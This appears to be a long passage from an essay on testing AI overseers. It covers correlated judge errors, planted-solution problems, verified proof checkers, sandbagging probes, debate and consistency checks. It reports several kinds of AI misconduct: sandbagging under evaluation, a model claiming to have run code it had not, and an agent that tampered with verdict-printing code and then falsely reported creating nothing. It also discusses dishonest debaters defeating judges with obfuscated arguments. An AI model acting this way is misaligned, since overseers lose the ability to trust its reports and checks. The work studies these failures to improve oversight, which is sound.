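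Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. Across nine judges, the tendency remained after they controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

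This is especially dangerous in a chain. The certification calculation assumes that a good certifier rejects 90% of bad candidates, whatever is wrong with them. But a finder that can't detect a certain kind of bug has no basis for marking down a checker that also misses it. The finder may even rate that checker above one that reports the bug, because it would treat the report as a false alarm. Every link would then tend to pass on the finder's blind spots.

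Adding more overseers at each level helps less than it seems. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, they provide about as much information on the average error rate as

*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judges. The three in Hossain and colleagues' comparison count as 1.4. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on how one sentence relates to another, and they counted as 2.2. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected from independent judges. Some of these may not be real mistakes, because the key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. Still, the panel did no better than its best member, apart from a gain of 0.2 percentage points on one dataset.

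The same thing happened on legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but without the answer key nobody could tell which one. Bug reports are easier to combine because people can check each one, and the reviewers in Litvak's benchmark caught more planted errors together than any one caught alone.

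Models of different kinds make less similar errors. Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But an overseer that makes different mistakes adds little if it makes far more of them. The small models were much less accurate, and on one of the two benchmarks the mixed panel's majority vote did worse than the vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

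The engineer also can't find shared blind spots by looking for disagreements. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an error common to all the evaluators shifts their average without causing any disagreement. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared mistakes, which again requires direct testing. The engineer can give the finder and the checker the same 300 planted flaws and count the ones that both miss. If each misses 30 and their errors are independent, she should expect about three shared misses. If she finds 18, the correlation between their misses is about 0.56. This result covers only the kinds of flaw she planted, and the two might overlap more on other kinds.

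### Chains in measurement

Laboratories have relied on chains of checks for much longer. Their checks are calibrations, and Yin models an agreed standard on them. A workshop's thermometer readings are traceable if a chain of calibrations links them to a national standard. JCGM's *2.41 metrological traceability*, an entry in the international vocabulary of measurement, requires the chain to be documented and unbroken, with each calibration contributing to the uncertainty. JCGM's *2.40 calibration hierarchy* adds that uncertainty necessarily increases along the chain.

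Uncertainty can grow quite slowly along a chain of thermometers, each calibrated against the one before. If each of ten links adds an unrelated uncertainty of 0.1 degrees, the total is about 0.3 degrees, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. But if all ten links are off by 0.1 degrees in the same direction, the total error is a full degree. Shared errors do the same harm in a chain of overseers.

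But in a chain of calibrations, each instrument is checked against a more accurate one, whereas in recursive oversight each overseer certifies a more capable one. A laboratory can also quantify the uncertainty of each link. The engineer can't do that for a link where the certifier is unable to judge the candidate's verdicts, so she can't calculate the uncertainty of the whole chain.

Possolo, Bruce and Watters, in *Metrological Traceability*, a guide from the US standards institute NIST, stress that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose. They also warn that using an instrument calibrated at NIST doesn't make a measurement traceable, because the laboratory also has to document how it made the measurement and every link back to the reference. Similarly, the finder's good score doesn't transfer to a checker just because the finder approved that checker.

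Laboratories also have something close to direct testing. NIST sells reference materials, such as a solution with a certified lead content, and a laboratory can measure the solution and compare its result with the certificate. The certified value comes from careful measurement, so it resembles an expert's answer key more than a planted flaw. But the certificate gives the value's uncertainty and an expiration date, and NIST reissues certificates when it revises its estimates. An engineer who had the same two details about her answer key could correct her overseers' scores for errors in the key and would know when to replace the items.

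## Which tasks beyond human ability can still have an answer key?

The engineer can test every overseer directly only if she has test items as hard as the work at each level. At the upper levels, neither she nor her colleagues could do that work. She may still be able to write an answer key for it, because she only has to establish the correct verdict, and she can use information that isn't available to someone solving the task from the problem alone.

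A task can have an answer key even if it is too hard for people to do. A laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no published method could recover them from the product in a practical amount of time on today's computers. Whoever chose the primes has the answer without having to factor the product. By contrast, most adults can write a letter of condolence, but that task has no answer key because nobody can fix in advance which letter is the right one.

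### Problems built backwards

The answer key to the factoring problem is complete, because a whole number has only one set of prime factors. The tester has to assume that her two numbers are prime, which fast tests can establish almost beyond doubt. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, but her key would still be right if someone found a quick method.

Factoring is a poor test of an overseer, though, because checking the answer is either trivial or hopeless. If a model gives both factors, the overseer only has to multiply them. If it says only that the smaller factor ends in 7, the overseer can't check the claim without factoring the number.

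Claims that an answer is the best possible make better test items. One example from physics is the spin glass, which can be pictured as thousands of switches, each up or down, with connections between some of them. Some connections require two switches to match, and others require them to differ. Each satisfied connection lowers the arrangement's energy by 1, and each violated one raises it by 1. The task is to find the arrangement with the lowest energy. Anyone can add up the energy of a proposed arrangement, but nobody can tell just by looking at it that no better one exists.

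*Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015) describes how to build such a problem around a known answer:

1. Choose an arrangement of the switches.
2. Pick a closed loop of connected switches, and set its connections so that the arrangement satisfies them all.
3. Reverse one connection in the loop, chosen at random.
4. Do the same for many other loops and add them together.

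In a loop of four connections, the chosen arrangement now satisfies three and violates one, so its energy is −3 + 1 = −2. Flipping a switch changes two of the loop's connections at once, so the number of violated ones stays odd and can't reach zero. No arrangement can therefore do better than −2 on this loop. If *Hⱼ* is the energy of loop *j*, then

min Σ *Hⱼ* ≥ Σ min *Hⱼ*,

and the chosen arrangement reaches the minimum on every loop, so the two sides are equal. With 1,000 loops of four, the lowest possible energy is −2,000, and the tester knows this without searching. Other arrangements may tie with hers, so she uses the energy as the key. With ordinary random problems she would be less certain. In *Temperature scaling law for quantum annealing optimizers* (2017), the researchers could only run a good solver on those until they were confident it had found the minimum.

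Problems like this can test an overseer that has to judge whether a plan, such as a delivery schedule, is the cheapest available. But the tester must assume that planted problems resemble natural ones, and they can differ in several ways.

The way a problem is constructed may give clues to its planted solution. In the satisfiability puzzles described earlier, suppose each clause lists three variables with a value for each, and at least one of the three values must be right. A clause can combine right and wrong values in eight ways, and the tester excludes the one where all three are wrong. In the other seven, 12 of the 21 values (57%) match the planted solution. A solver can therefore guess a variable's value by choosing the one that appears in more clauses. For a variable that appears in 100 clauses, this guess is right about nine times in ten.

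The number of constraints also matters. *The Quantum Adiabatic Algorithm applied to random optimization problems* (2012) reports that in one family of planted puzzles, adding constraints makes them harder at first and then easier. Planting can produce a solvable puzzle with so many constraints that a random puzzle of the same kind would almost certainly have no solution.

Finally, a problem may be hard only for certain methods. In a puzzle called XORSAT, each constraint fixes whether the sum of several variables is odd or even. *Generating Hard Ising Instances With Planted Solutions Using Post-Quantum Cryptographic Protocols* (2023) points out that methods that search by making small changes struggle with these puzzles, while Gaussian elimination, a standard way to solve simultaneous equations, solves them easily. An overseer that notices the structure will find the items much easier than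 the tester intended.

Researchers have ways to reduce these differences. *The Wishart planted ensemble* (2019) describes "quiet planting", which Krzakala and Zdeborová used to make network-colouring problems with the same properties as random ones. In *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions* (2019), Perera, Hamze and colleagues built spin glasses from small pieces that share a solution, and could vary the difficulty widely by changing the mix of pieces. *Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances* (2016) makes planted problems harder by swapping loops while keeping track of the lowest energy. These methods all apply to puzzles with a precise mathematical form, and a puzzle that resembles a random one won't necessarily resemble a real delivery schedule.

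### Breaking work that nobody could have written

The engineer can also damage work far beyond her ability, for example by reversing a comparison in a program she could never have written or deleting a line from a proof she can't follow. But it is hard to know whether the edit did any harm.

For a program, she can be certain if she finds an input for which the altered version does something its requirements forbid. Without such an input, she may have changed nothing that matters. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, gives an idea of how often this happens. He had AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, write programs that check the answers of automated solvers, along with machine-checked proofs that these programs are sound. A tool then made 500 small changes to verified code. Eight of the altered programs didn't compile, and the verifier rejected 396 of the other 492. An AI agent read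 the code for the remaining 96 and classified the changes:

| Effect of the change | Number |
|---|---|
| The program rejects more than before, which its stated requirement allows | 32 |
| It affects code whose output another program checks | 25 |
| It affects an example function that has no stated requirement or still meets it | 19 |
| None | 10 |
| It affects the code that reports the verdict | 5 |
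| It alters a starting state that the requirement leaves open | 5 |

Counting all 492 changes as flaws would have put many doubtful entries in the answer key. Some of the 396 rejections are also uncertain, because a verifier rejects even a correct program if the proof attached to it no longer fits.

Proofs raise a similar problem. If the engineer deletes a step and the proof checker rejects the proof, the written proof has a gap, but the theorem is still true and an expert might fill the gap in seconds. She can be more confident that the flaw is serious if the theorem itself is false. Philipp tested his checkers with five false proofs that a formula had no solution. A separate solver had already found a solution to each formula, so every proof had to contain an error.

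Machine-checked work also lets the engineer measure false alarms more reliably. If a proof checker has accepted a proof that the unaltered module meets its requirement, she knows the module is sound in that respect.

The overseer must not be able to run the checker during the test, or it will do that instead of judging the item itself. These items therefore suit an overseer that has to read code or arguments unaided, as it would on live work that comes without a formal proof. They cover only flaws the engineer knows how to introduce. She can break a step in a proof, but probably can't invent a plausible strategy that fails for a deep reason.

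### What a proof checker leaves open

Philipp's checkers deal with answers that nobody can verify by inspection. When a solver reports that a problem has a solution, it can display the solution. When it reports that none exists, there is nothing to look at, so it has to supply a proof. Suppose two statements, *x* and *y*, must meet four conditions:

1. *x* or *y* is true.
2. *x* is true or *y* is false.
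3. *x* is false or *y* is true.
4. *x* is false or *y* is false.

If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true and condition 2 would make it false, so *x* must be true. Then condition 3 makes *y* true and condition 4 makes it false, so no solution exists. The proof lists the conditions to use at each step, so a checker only has to follow it. Real proofs of this kind can fill several gigabytes, but checking them takes no more insight than checking this one.

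A valid proof may still establish something other than what people meant. Philipp found a clear case in Sundance, a solver that produces proofs. He gave it a script that assumes *x* = 1, withdraws that assumption, assumes *x* = 2 and then checks whether the assumptions are consistent. They are, but Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that *x* can't equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified checker accepted the proof, which was valid but for a different problem from the one in the script.

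The same gap exists between what people intend a program to do and what its formal specification requires. No person reviewed the agents' code or proofs, which ran to about 132,000 lines. People did have to review about 5,100 lines of specifications, because no tool could decide whether these matched what people intended. For example, the specification for one proof checker requires only that the formula has no solution whenever the checker accepts a proof. A checker that secretly rejected some valid proofs, or leaked its input to an outsider, would still meet this specification.

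Philipp also lists other things that people still have to trust: the core of the proof assistant, the compilers, the part of the verifier that reads the source code, several programs that read input, the code that prints the verdict, and the tools that keep the agents from tampering. Several of these failed at some point:

- **Reading the input.** Two programs read a specially crafted name differently, and the system certified a false result. An independent reviewer found the fault after the agents' own tests had passed.
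- **Printing the verdict.** An AI agent with instructions to attack the system changed the printing code so that it could announce a rejected proof as verified. Its final report stated that it had created nothing.
- **Checking the proof.** An older checker, drat-trim, reads −010 as −8, because it treats a number with a leading zero as octal. It therefore accepted a proof that a solvable formula had no solution.

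Philipp then tested the system's safeguards with planted flaws. The verified checkers and the tool that validates translations stopped all 44 attacks on them. The ordinary tools that check the agents' work let through 14 of 17 attacks. After repairs they stopped all 17, but Philipp had designed the repairs with those attacks in mind, so the second result is little evidence of how the tools would handle new ones.

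The engineer can test a reviewer of specifications by altering one so that it means something different. At most one version can match the intended meaning exactly. To know whether the original does, she has to ask whoever wanted the program.

### Answers that arrive later

The outcome of a forecast can serve as an answer key that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the overseer. Nobody has that key when the overseer gives its verdict, so a forecast isn't strictly a known-answer item. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) contains 11 forecasts about AI models that had not yet come out, registered before the researchers had data on them. One forecast is that Claude Opus 4.8 will score between 9 and 10 on a measure of safety, and it counts as wrong if the score is below 9. Setting the threshold beforehand stops the researchers from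 deciding afterwards what counts as success. The researchers did not register the forecasts with an outside body, so readers have to trust them to report every result.

A single outcome reveals little about a forecast expressed as a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, a penalty of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is *q*, the average penalty is

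(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

The first term comes from the forecaster's error and the second from chance. For events with a true probability of 70%, an overseer that assigns 70% has an average penalty of 0.21, and one that assigns 90% has 0.25. It would take about 80 independent settled questions to distinguish that difference from chance.

Experiments can also provide an answer key. If a model claims that a new alloy will bear a certain load, a laboratory can check by pulling a sample until it breaks, without knowing why the alloy is strong. If the laboratory already has the result and has kept it from the overseer, the claim is a genuine known-answer item. The tester still has to trust that the measurement is accurate and that the experiment tests what the model claimed.

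A company can test an overseer whose reasoning nobody understands by checking its verdicts against outcomes, as long as the outcomes arrive in time. If a question takes ten years to settle, the answer will test an overseer that the company stopped using long ago. The overseer's verdict can also prevent the outcome. If the overseer warns that a program will crash and the company cancels the release, nobody learns whether the warning was right. The company could release a random sample of the rejected programs anyway, but not if a failure might be dangerous.

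### Questions settled by running the model

Questions about how an AI model behaves can often be settled in minutes, by running it. The research organisation Transluce wants to train overseers on a huge supply of such questions. Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* sets out the plan. Each question takes the form of a short program that does something to the model under study and records what happens. To look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, the program works like this:

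1. Claude Opus 4.8 writes 20 tasks that fit a description, such as moderately difficult coding problems.
2. The model under study attempts each task twice, once with a label announcing a safety evaluation and once without.
3. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10.
4. The program records whether the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the label, and then records the description of the tasks.

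During training, the overseer receives the program and the result of the comparison, and has to predict the description. If it learns to do this well, people can ask it in which situations the model sandbags. Transluce hopes to take about 100,000 programs from published experiments and run each on about 10,000 inputs. Reinforcement learning would then teach the overseer to find rare behaviours, and further training would teach it to turn people's questions into programs, which they could run themselves to check its answers.

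So the proposal does rely on answers produced by running a model. Transluce argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'", because it records whatever the program produced. That is true of the output, but many of the programs, including this one, call AI judges, so the recorded answer is partly a judge's opinion. Transluce itself describes such judges as a cheap proxy for human judgement.

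The program may also fail to capture the question. A label about a safety evaluation might make the model more cautious, and a judge might rate cautious replies as less skilful. The gap in ratings would then exceed 1.5 points without any sandbagging. Because of this specification gap, an overseer could learn to predict the program's output perfectly without learning to recognise sandbagging. Programs that only compare numbers inside the model don't need a judge, but someone still has to decide what the numbers mean.

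Transluce's proposal reports no results. Jacob Steinhardt presented it in a September talk, *Oversight Foundation Models* (2026). The talk's abstract mentions overseers with up to 1.1 trillion parameters but gives no scores.

A smaller experiment with code published by Transluce does report some. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B in a second role, the observer, to answer questions about its usual role, the assistant. The researchers got the answers by sampling the assistant's replies, which they hid from the observer, though another AI model wrote many of the questions and answers from those samples. For some questions, they secretly told the assistant to adopt a trait, such as talking like a pirate, and the observer had to infer it.

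They then tested the observer on five kinds of misbehaviour outside its training, such as changing a moral judgement to please the user. The observer's average AUROC was 0.907, against 0.828 for a more capable model that read the transcripts and 0.776 for asking the assistant directly. Two larger models trained on the same questions scored 0.684 and 0.647, so the observer probably benefits from sharing the assistant's internal workings. But when the methods had to reason and state a probability, the observer scored about the same as an outside model (0.823 and 0.822). The researchers studied a single model, and one of their test sets had just 40 items. They also advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, since it might learn to evade them.

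Other overseers trained on questions with easily made answer keys have transferred less well. Activation oracles are models trained, largely by predicting nearby text, to answer questions about another model's internal activity. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that some publicly released oracles gave vague answers or confidently made things up on safety questions outside their training. Many of their apparent successes came from paraphrasing the nearby text.

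An answer key can be made without judges. *PyINE* (St-Charles, Palmas and colleagues) scores overseers against records of what a program did as it ran. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) generated a billion responses from a very small model, 50 million for each of 20 prompts, and used simple text searches to find behaviours such as swearing or slipping into Chinese. The rarest behaviour in its tasks appears about once in 100,000 responses. The paper then tested methods that try to produce typical examples of a behaviour without so much sampling, which is close to what Transluce wants its overseer to do. None was accurate while using little compute. *PosteriorBench*'s key is very reliable, but only for behaviours that a text search can recognise.

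Running a model can prove that it does something, but not that it never does. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) used the results of an earlier automated search as an answer key. The search had found prompts that made a Qwen model claim to have run code when it hadn't. In about a million attempts, it had found none that made the model lash out at the user. But the search program chose which prompts to try, and it may have missed the ones that work. The rule of three would put the rate of outbursts below about three in a million only if the attempts were a random sample of ordinary use.

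In each of these cases, a procedure determines the answer without anyone judging how good the work is. The tester multiplies two numbers, adds up an energy, runs a proof checker, waits for an event or samples a model. The procedure can take a lot of resources, as with the billion responses, but the tester must be able to carry it out even when she can't solve the task. She must also be confident that it gives the answer to the question she meant to ask.

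## What is lost where no answer key can be built?

For some tasks no such procedure exists, and they include several for which people would most like a reliable AI overseer.

Judging a research direction is one task for which no answer key can be built. Suppose an institute asks an overseer whether a proposed programme deserves five years of funding. A tester can't plant a flaw in the proposal and record it as the known answer, because researchers disagree about what separates a good direction from a bad one. If she waits five years, she learns how the funded programme turned out, but not what the rejected ones would have produced, and a programme that deserved funding can still fail. Old proposals with known outcomes are little help, because an overseer trained on the scientific literature has probably read how they ended.

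Long-term plans have the same problem, and people also revise them along the way, so the eventual outcome results from a different plan than the one the overseer judged.

A safety argument is meant to show that a system, such as a company's new AI model, won't cause serious harm. A tester could change a number in the argument and see whether the overseer notices. But the overseer also has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and often there is no agreed standard for that. If the company releases the model and nothing goes wrong, that doesn't show the argument was sound, because the company may have been lucky.

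Any work, even a 40-line module, can contain a kind of flaw that no one has thought of. The engineer can't plant such a flaw because she can't conceive of it.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In mathematics, work with an answer key can be compared directly with work without one. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step.

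OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae credits outside experts with finding the sign error, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found the problems.

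A Lean proof gives the tester an answer key for the theorem. An overseer that reads the English manuscript and declares the theorem false is wrong. It could still be right to report a gap in the English argument, because the Lean proof may take a different route. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* describes such a case, OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. A Cambridge team found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the paper, although the team's leader thought the Lean code did contain a solution.

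The key also covers only the theorem as stated in Lean. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) mentions a manuscript in the collection that requires a two-dimensional object, but the Lean version omits that requirement.

A Lean proof also doesn't settle whether a result matters. According to Infobae, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in number theory and found seven noteworthy. Another specialist might choose a different seven, and no answer key could determine which specialist was right.

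### Four things the tester loses

With an answer key, the tester can put an upper bound on the overseer's miss rate. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof. The tester could make those theorems provably false and give the altered manuscripts to an overseer. If it caught all 156, its miss rate on such changes would be below about 2% by the rule of three.

She can't calculate a bound like this for the other manuscripts, because she doesn't know how many of them were flawed. OpenAI withdrew or revised 17, all counted here as flawed, although some of the revisions were minor. If the collection contained 20 flawed manuscripts, the checkers caught 85% of them, but if it contained 170, they caught only 10%.

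The blogger thezvi argues in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model's own checking must be fairly good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by now. This is some evidence, but how strong it is depends on how many of the papers anyone has worked through. Infobae quotes one mathematician who called some of the texts "AI slop" and reports that another couldn't understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

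Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports that a verification system called OSVerify later found mistakes that OpenAI's own model had overlooked in 11 of the preprints. In OSVerify, one AI agent proposes errors and another checks them. Liu also describes a number theory paper in which three leading AI systems found no error over 12 rounds of review, while OSVerify found one. Liu works with the system's developers and presents these cases as selected successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often OSVerify detects errors. But the number theory case shows that 12 rounds of review without a reported error can be weak evidence that a paper is correct.

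The tester also loses the false-alarm rate. *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), written by a mathematician, reports that when its author asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, the model called at least one prominent result "a serious hallucination". This was a false alarm if the result has a Lean proof of the right statement. Without such a proof, nobody can score the verdict until an expert works through the paper. In mathematics the tester loses only part of the false-alarm rate, because some objections are easy to check. For example, a mathematician can confirm a sign error by redoing the calculation. But the tester has no way to score an overseer's objection that a research direction will lead nowhere.

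A third loss is coverage of unknown types of flaw. A proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow, whether or not anyone has seen that kind of mistake before. A test with planted flaws covers only the types the tester planted. If the overseer catches a share *D* of flaws of known types, and unknown types make up a share *w* of all flaws, its overall detection rate lies between

(1 − *w*)*D* and (1 − *w*)*D* + *w*.

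With *D* at 95% and *w* at 20%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 76% to 96%. In practice the tester doesn't know *w* either.

Finally, the tester may be unable to rank two overseers that are both better than she is. Suppose overseers A and B disagree about 100 manuscripts, and A is right about 60 of them and B about the other 40. A key would show her that A is better, but without one she has to judge each case herself. If she gets 70% of them right, she sides with A 54 times and correctly picks A. If she gets only 30% right, because the wrong verdicts sound more convincing, she sides with A 46 times and picks B. More cases would then only make her more confident in the wrong choice, and she needs a key to find out how often she is right.

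### Extrapolating from easy tasks to hard ones

One substitute is to train an overseer on tasks that people can judge and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model standing in for people:

1. They trained the weak model, the supervisor, on correct answers.
2. The supervisor answered new questions and got some of them wrong.
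3. They trained a much stronger model, the student, on the supervisor's answers, including the wrong ones.
4. They compared the student with a copy of the strong model trained on correct answers, whose score they treated as the ceiling.

The result is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to stick to its own confident answers. But the task in the study closest to an overseer's job was predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and on that task students recovered only about 10%.

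Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways their experiment may be easier than the real problem. A future model may imitate people's mistakes more readily than GPT-4 imitated those of a small model, because it is trained on so much human writing. GPT-4's original training data may also have included similar tasks with people's answers, and no such data exists for work beyond human ability.

Other researchers have trained models on easy problems and tested them on hard ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) found that training on easy examples usually gave 70% to 100% of the improvement that training on hard examples gave. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained an evaluator on the three easier levels of a set of competition math problems. The evaluator could then help pick out correct solutions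 at the two harder levels, which is closer to what an overseer does.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues were less optimistic in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025). They ranked questions by how thousands of language models had performed on them, rather than by how hard people find them. Training only on easy questions or only on hard ones did not consistently improve performance across the full range of difficulty.

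In all of these studies, even the hard problems have known answers. The gap between easy and hard exam questions may also be a poor guide to the gap between an exam question and a research direction.

### Letting a stronger model plant the flaws

A stronger model might be able to plant subtle flaws in work that the engineer doesn't understand. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a large model to write solutions that a much smaller verifier would accept, correct ones in one role and wrong ones in another. They then trained the verifier on both kinds, and over several rounds it became harder to fool.

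Kirchner and colleagues used school mathematics problems with recorded answers, so they never had to trust the large model's claim that a solution was wrong. The engineer would have to trust such claims on work without an answer key. Suppose the model edits a 500-page safety argument and reports that it has weakened an assumption on page 212, so that the conclusion no longer follows. Because she can't follow the argument, she can confirm that the text changed but not that the change did any harm. The model could also help a weak overseer pass by deliberately planting only flaws that the overseer catches.

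If the model can supply an input that makes an altered program fail, the overseer has an ordinary answer key and doesn't need to trust the model. This helps much less with safety arguments and research directions, which often have no equivalent of a failing input.

### Checking for consistency

People can sometimes tell that two of an overseer's verdicts contradict each other even when they don't know which one is right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) built tests on this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. A strong chess engine gave equivalent positions very different evaluations. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to his record.

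If two items must have the same verdict and the overseer gives them different ones, it has made at least one mistake. If this happens in 12 of 100 pairs, at least 12 of the 200 verdicts are wrong, an error rate of at least 6%. An answer key would give an upper bound on the error rate, but a consistency check can give only a lower bound. If all 100 pairs agree, the lower bound is zero, and every verdict could still be wrong.

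Consistency may still be a useful sign of accuracy. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, a trader can sell it a bet on each for 60 cents that pays one dollar if that candidate wins. At most one can win, so the trader keeps at least 20 cents. Models that were more consistent by this measure also tended to forecast better.

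But a forecaster that gives every yes-or-no question a 50% chance passes many of these checks and is useless. An overseer trained to be consistent could learn to repeat the same mistake every time.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes another substitute, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which argued better. The person doesn't have to understand the whole question, because each debater has a reason to point out the other's weakest claim. The method works if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose it.

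The best-known results come from Khan, Hughes and colleagues' *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), in which debaters who had read a story argued before judges who hadn't. Human judges answered 88% of questions about the stories correctly after the debates, compared with 60% without them.

Higher accuracy among judges isn't enough to show that debate favours honesty, as Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, explain. A judge who believed everything would also be accurate if the AI system happened to be honest. They therefore measured how much an agent gains from telling the truth:

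log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability that the judge gives the true answer when the agent argues for it, and *p*(false) is the probability that the judge gives the false answer when the agent argues for that. If the judge believes the honest agent with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is about 0.29. A judge who believes everything scores zero. Debate did best in a small trial with 100 school mathematics problems and GPT-4o mini as the judge. When the judge questioned a single agent instead, honesty paid less than when the judge answered alone.

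Barnes and Christiano described the main objection in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020). A dishonest debater can defend a false claim with an argument of, say, 500 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step, and the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where it is either. The judge sees 500 plausible steps and no specific objection, so the dishonest debater wins.

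Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim a person can judge.

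The estimator no longer has to find the flaw, because it can give each of the 500 steps a probability of 99.8%. If the steps are independent, the chance that they all hold is only about 37%, so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover could challenge an estimate, but if it can't find the bad step either, it has no basis for choosing which one.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than its opponent. Their result assumes, among other things, that there is an argument for the truth whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the estimates. An honest proof with 500 essential steps fails this condition, because it looks just like a dishonest one to an estimator that can't check the steps. Nobody knows how many true claims about research directions or safety have arguments that meet this condition.

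### The evidence comes from tasks with keys

Researchers want these substitutes for tasks without keys, but most of the evidence for them comes from tasks that have keys:

| Substitute | Test | Source of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-to-strong training | Burns and colleagues' language tasks | Labels in existing test sets |
| Evaluators trained on easy problems | Sun and colleagues' competition mathematics | Recorded answers |
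| Flaws from a stronger model | Kirchner and colleagues' school mathematics | Recorded answers |
| Consistency checks | Paleka and colleagues' forecasts | Events that had since taken place |
| Debate | Khan and colleagues' stories | An existing answer key |
| Debate | Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' school mathematics | Recorded answers |

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that methods that do well on their benchmark may work only where correct answers are available. This limitation is hard to avoid, since researchers need correct answers to find out whether a method leads to them.

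Consistency checks and prover-estimator debate are partial exceptions. Consistency checks can expose errors without a key, as they did with the chess engine, but researchers need a key to show that consistent models are more accurate. The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is a mathematical proof, but the proof doesn't show that real debates meet its assumptions.

Success on a task with a key can also come from something that doesn't carry over to tasks without one. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes Bowman and colleagues' experiment and suggests that participants may have answered the exam questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 30% of some two-choice questions, and the model is right 70% of the time, including on the questions she doesn't know. If she guesses on the rest, she scores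 65%. If she defers to the model on them, she scores 79%, better than either of them alone. But on questions where she knows nothing, deferring gives her the same 70% as the model, and she provides no oversight.

The transcripts give this explanation some support. On the exam questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the model at all, and those who answered incorrectly had exchanged more messages with it on average. Neither pattern appeared on the story questions, which participants could rarely answer from their own knowledge because they had no time to read the stories in full.

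In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 people research a model's answers online, half of them with guidance from the same model. The guidance didn't help overall. In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. The researchers used simple methods and didn't test long debates, so we can't infer much about long debates from this result.

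### Is it reasonable to extrapolate?

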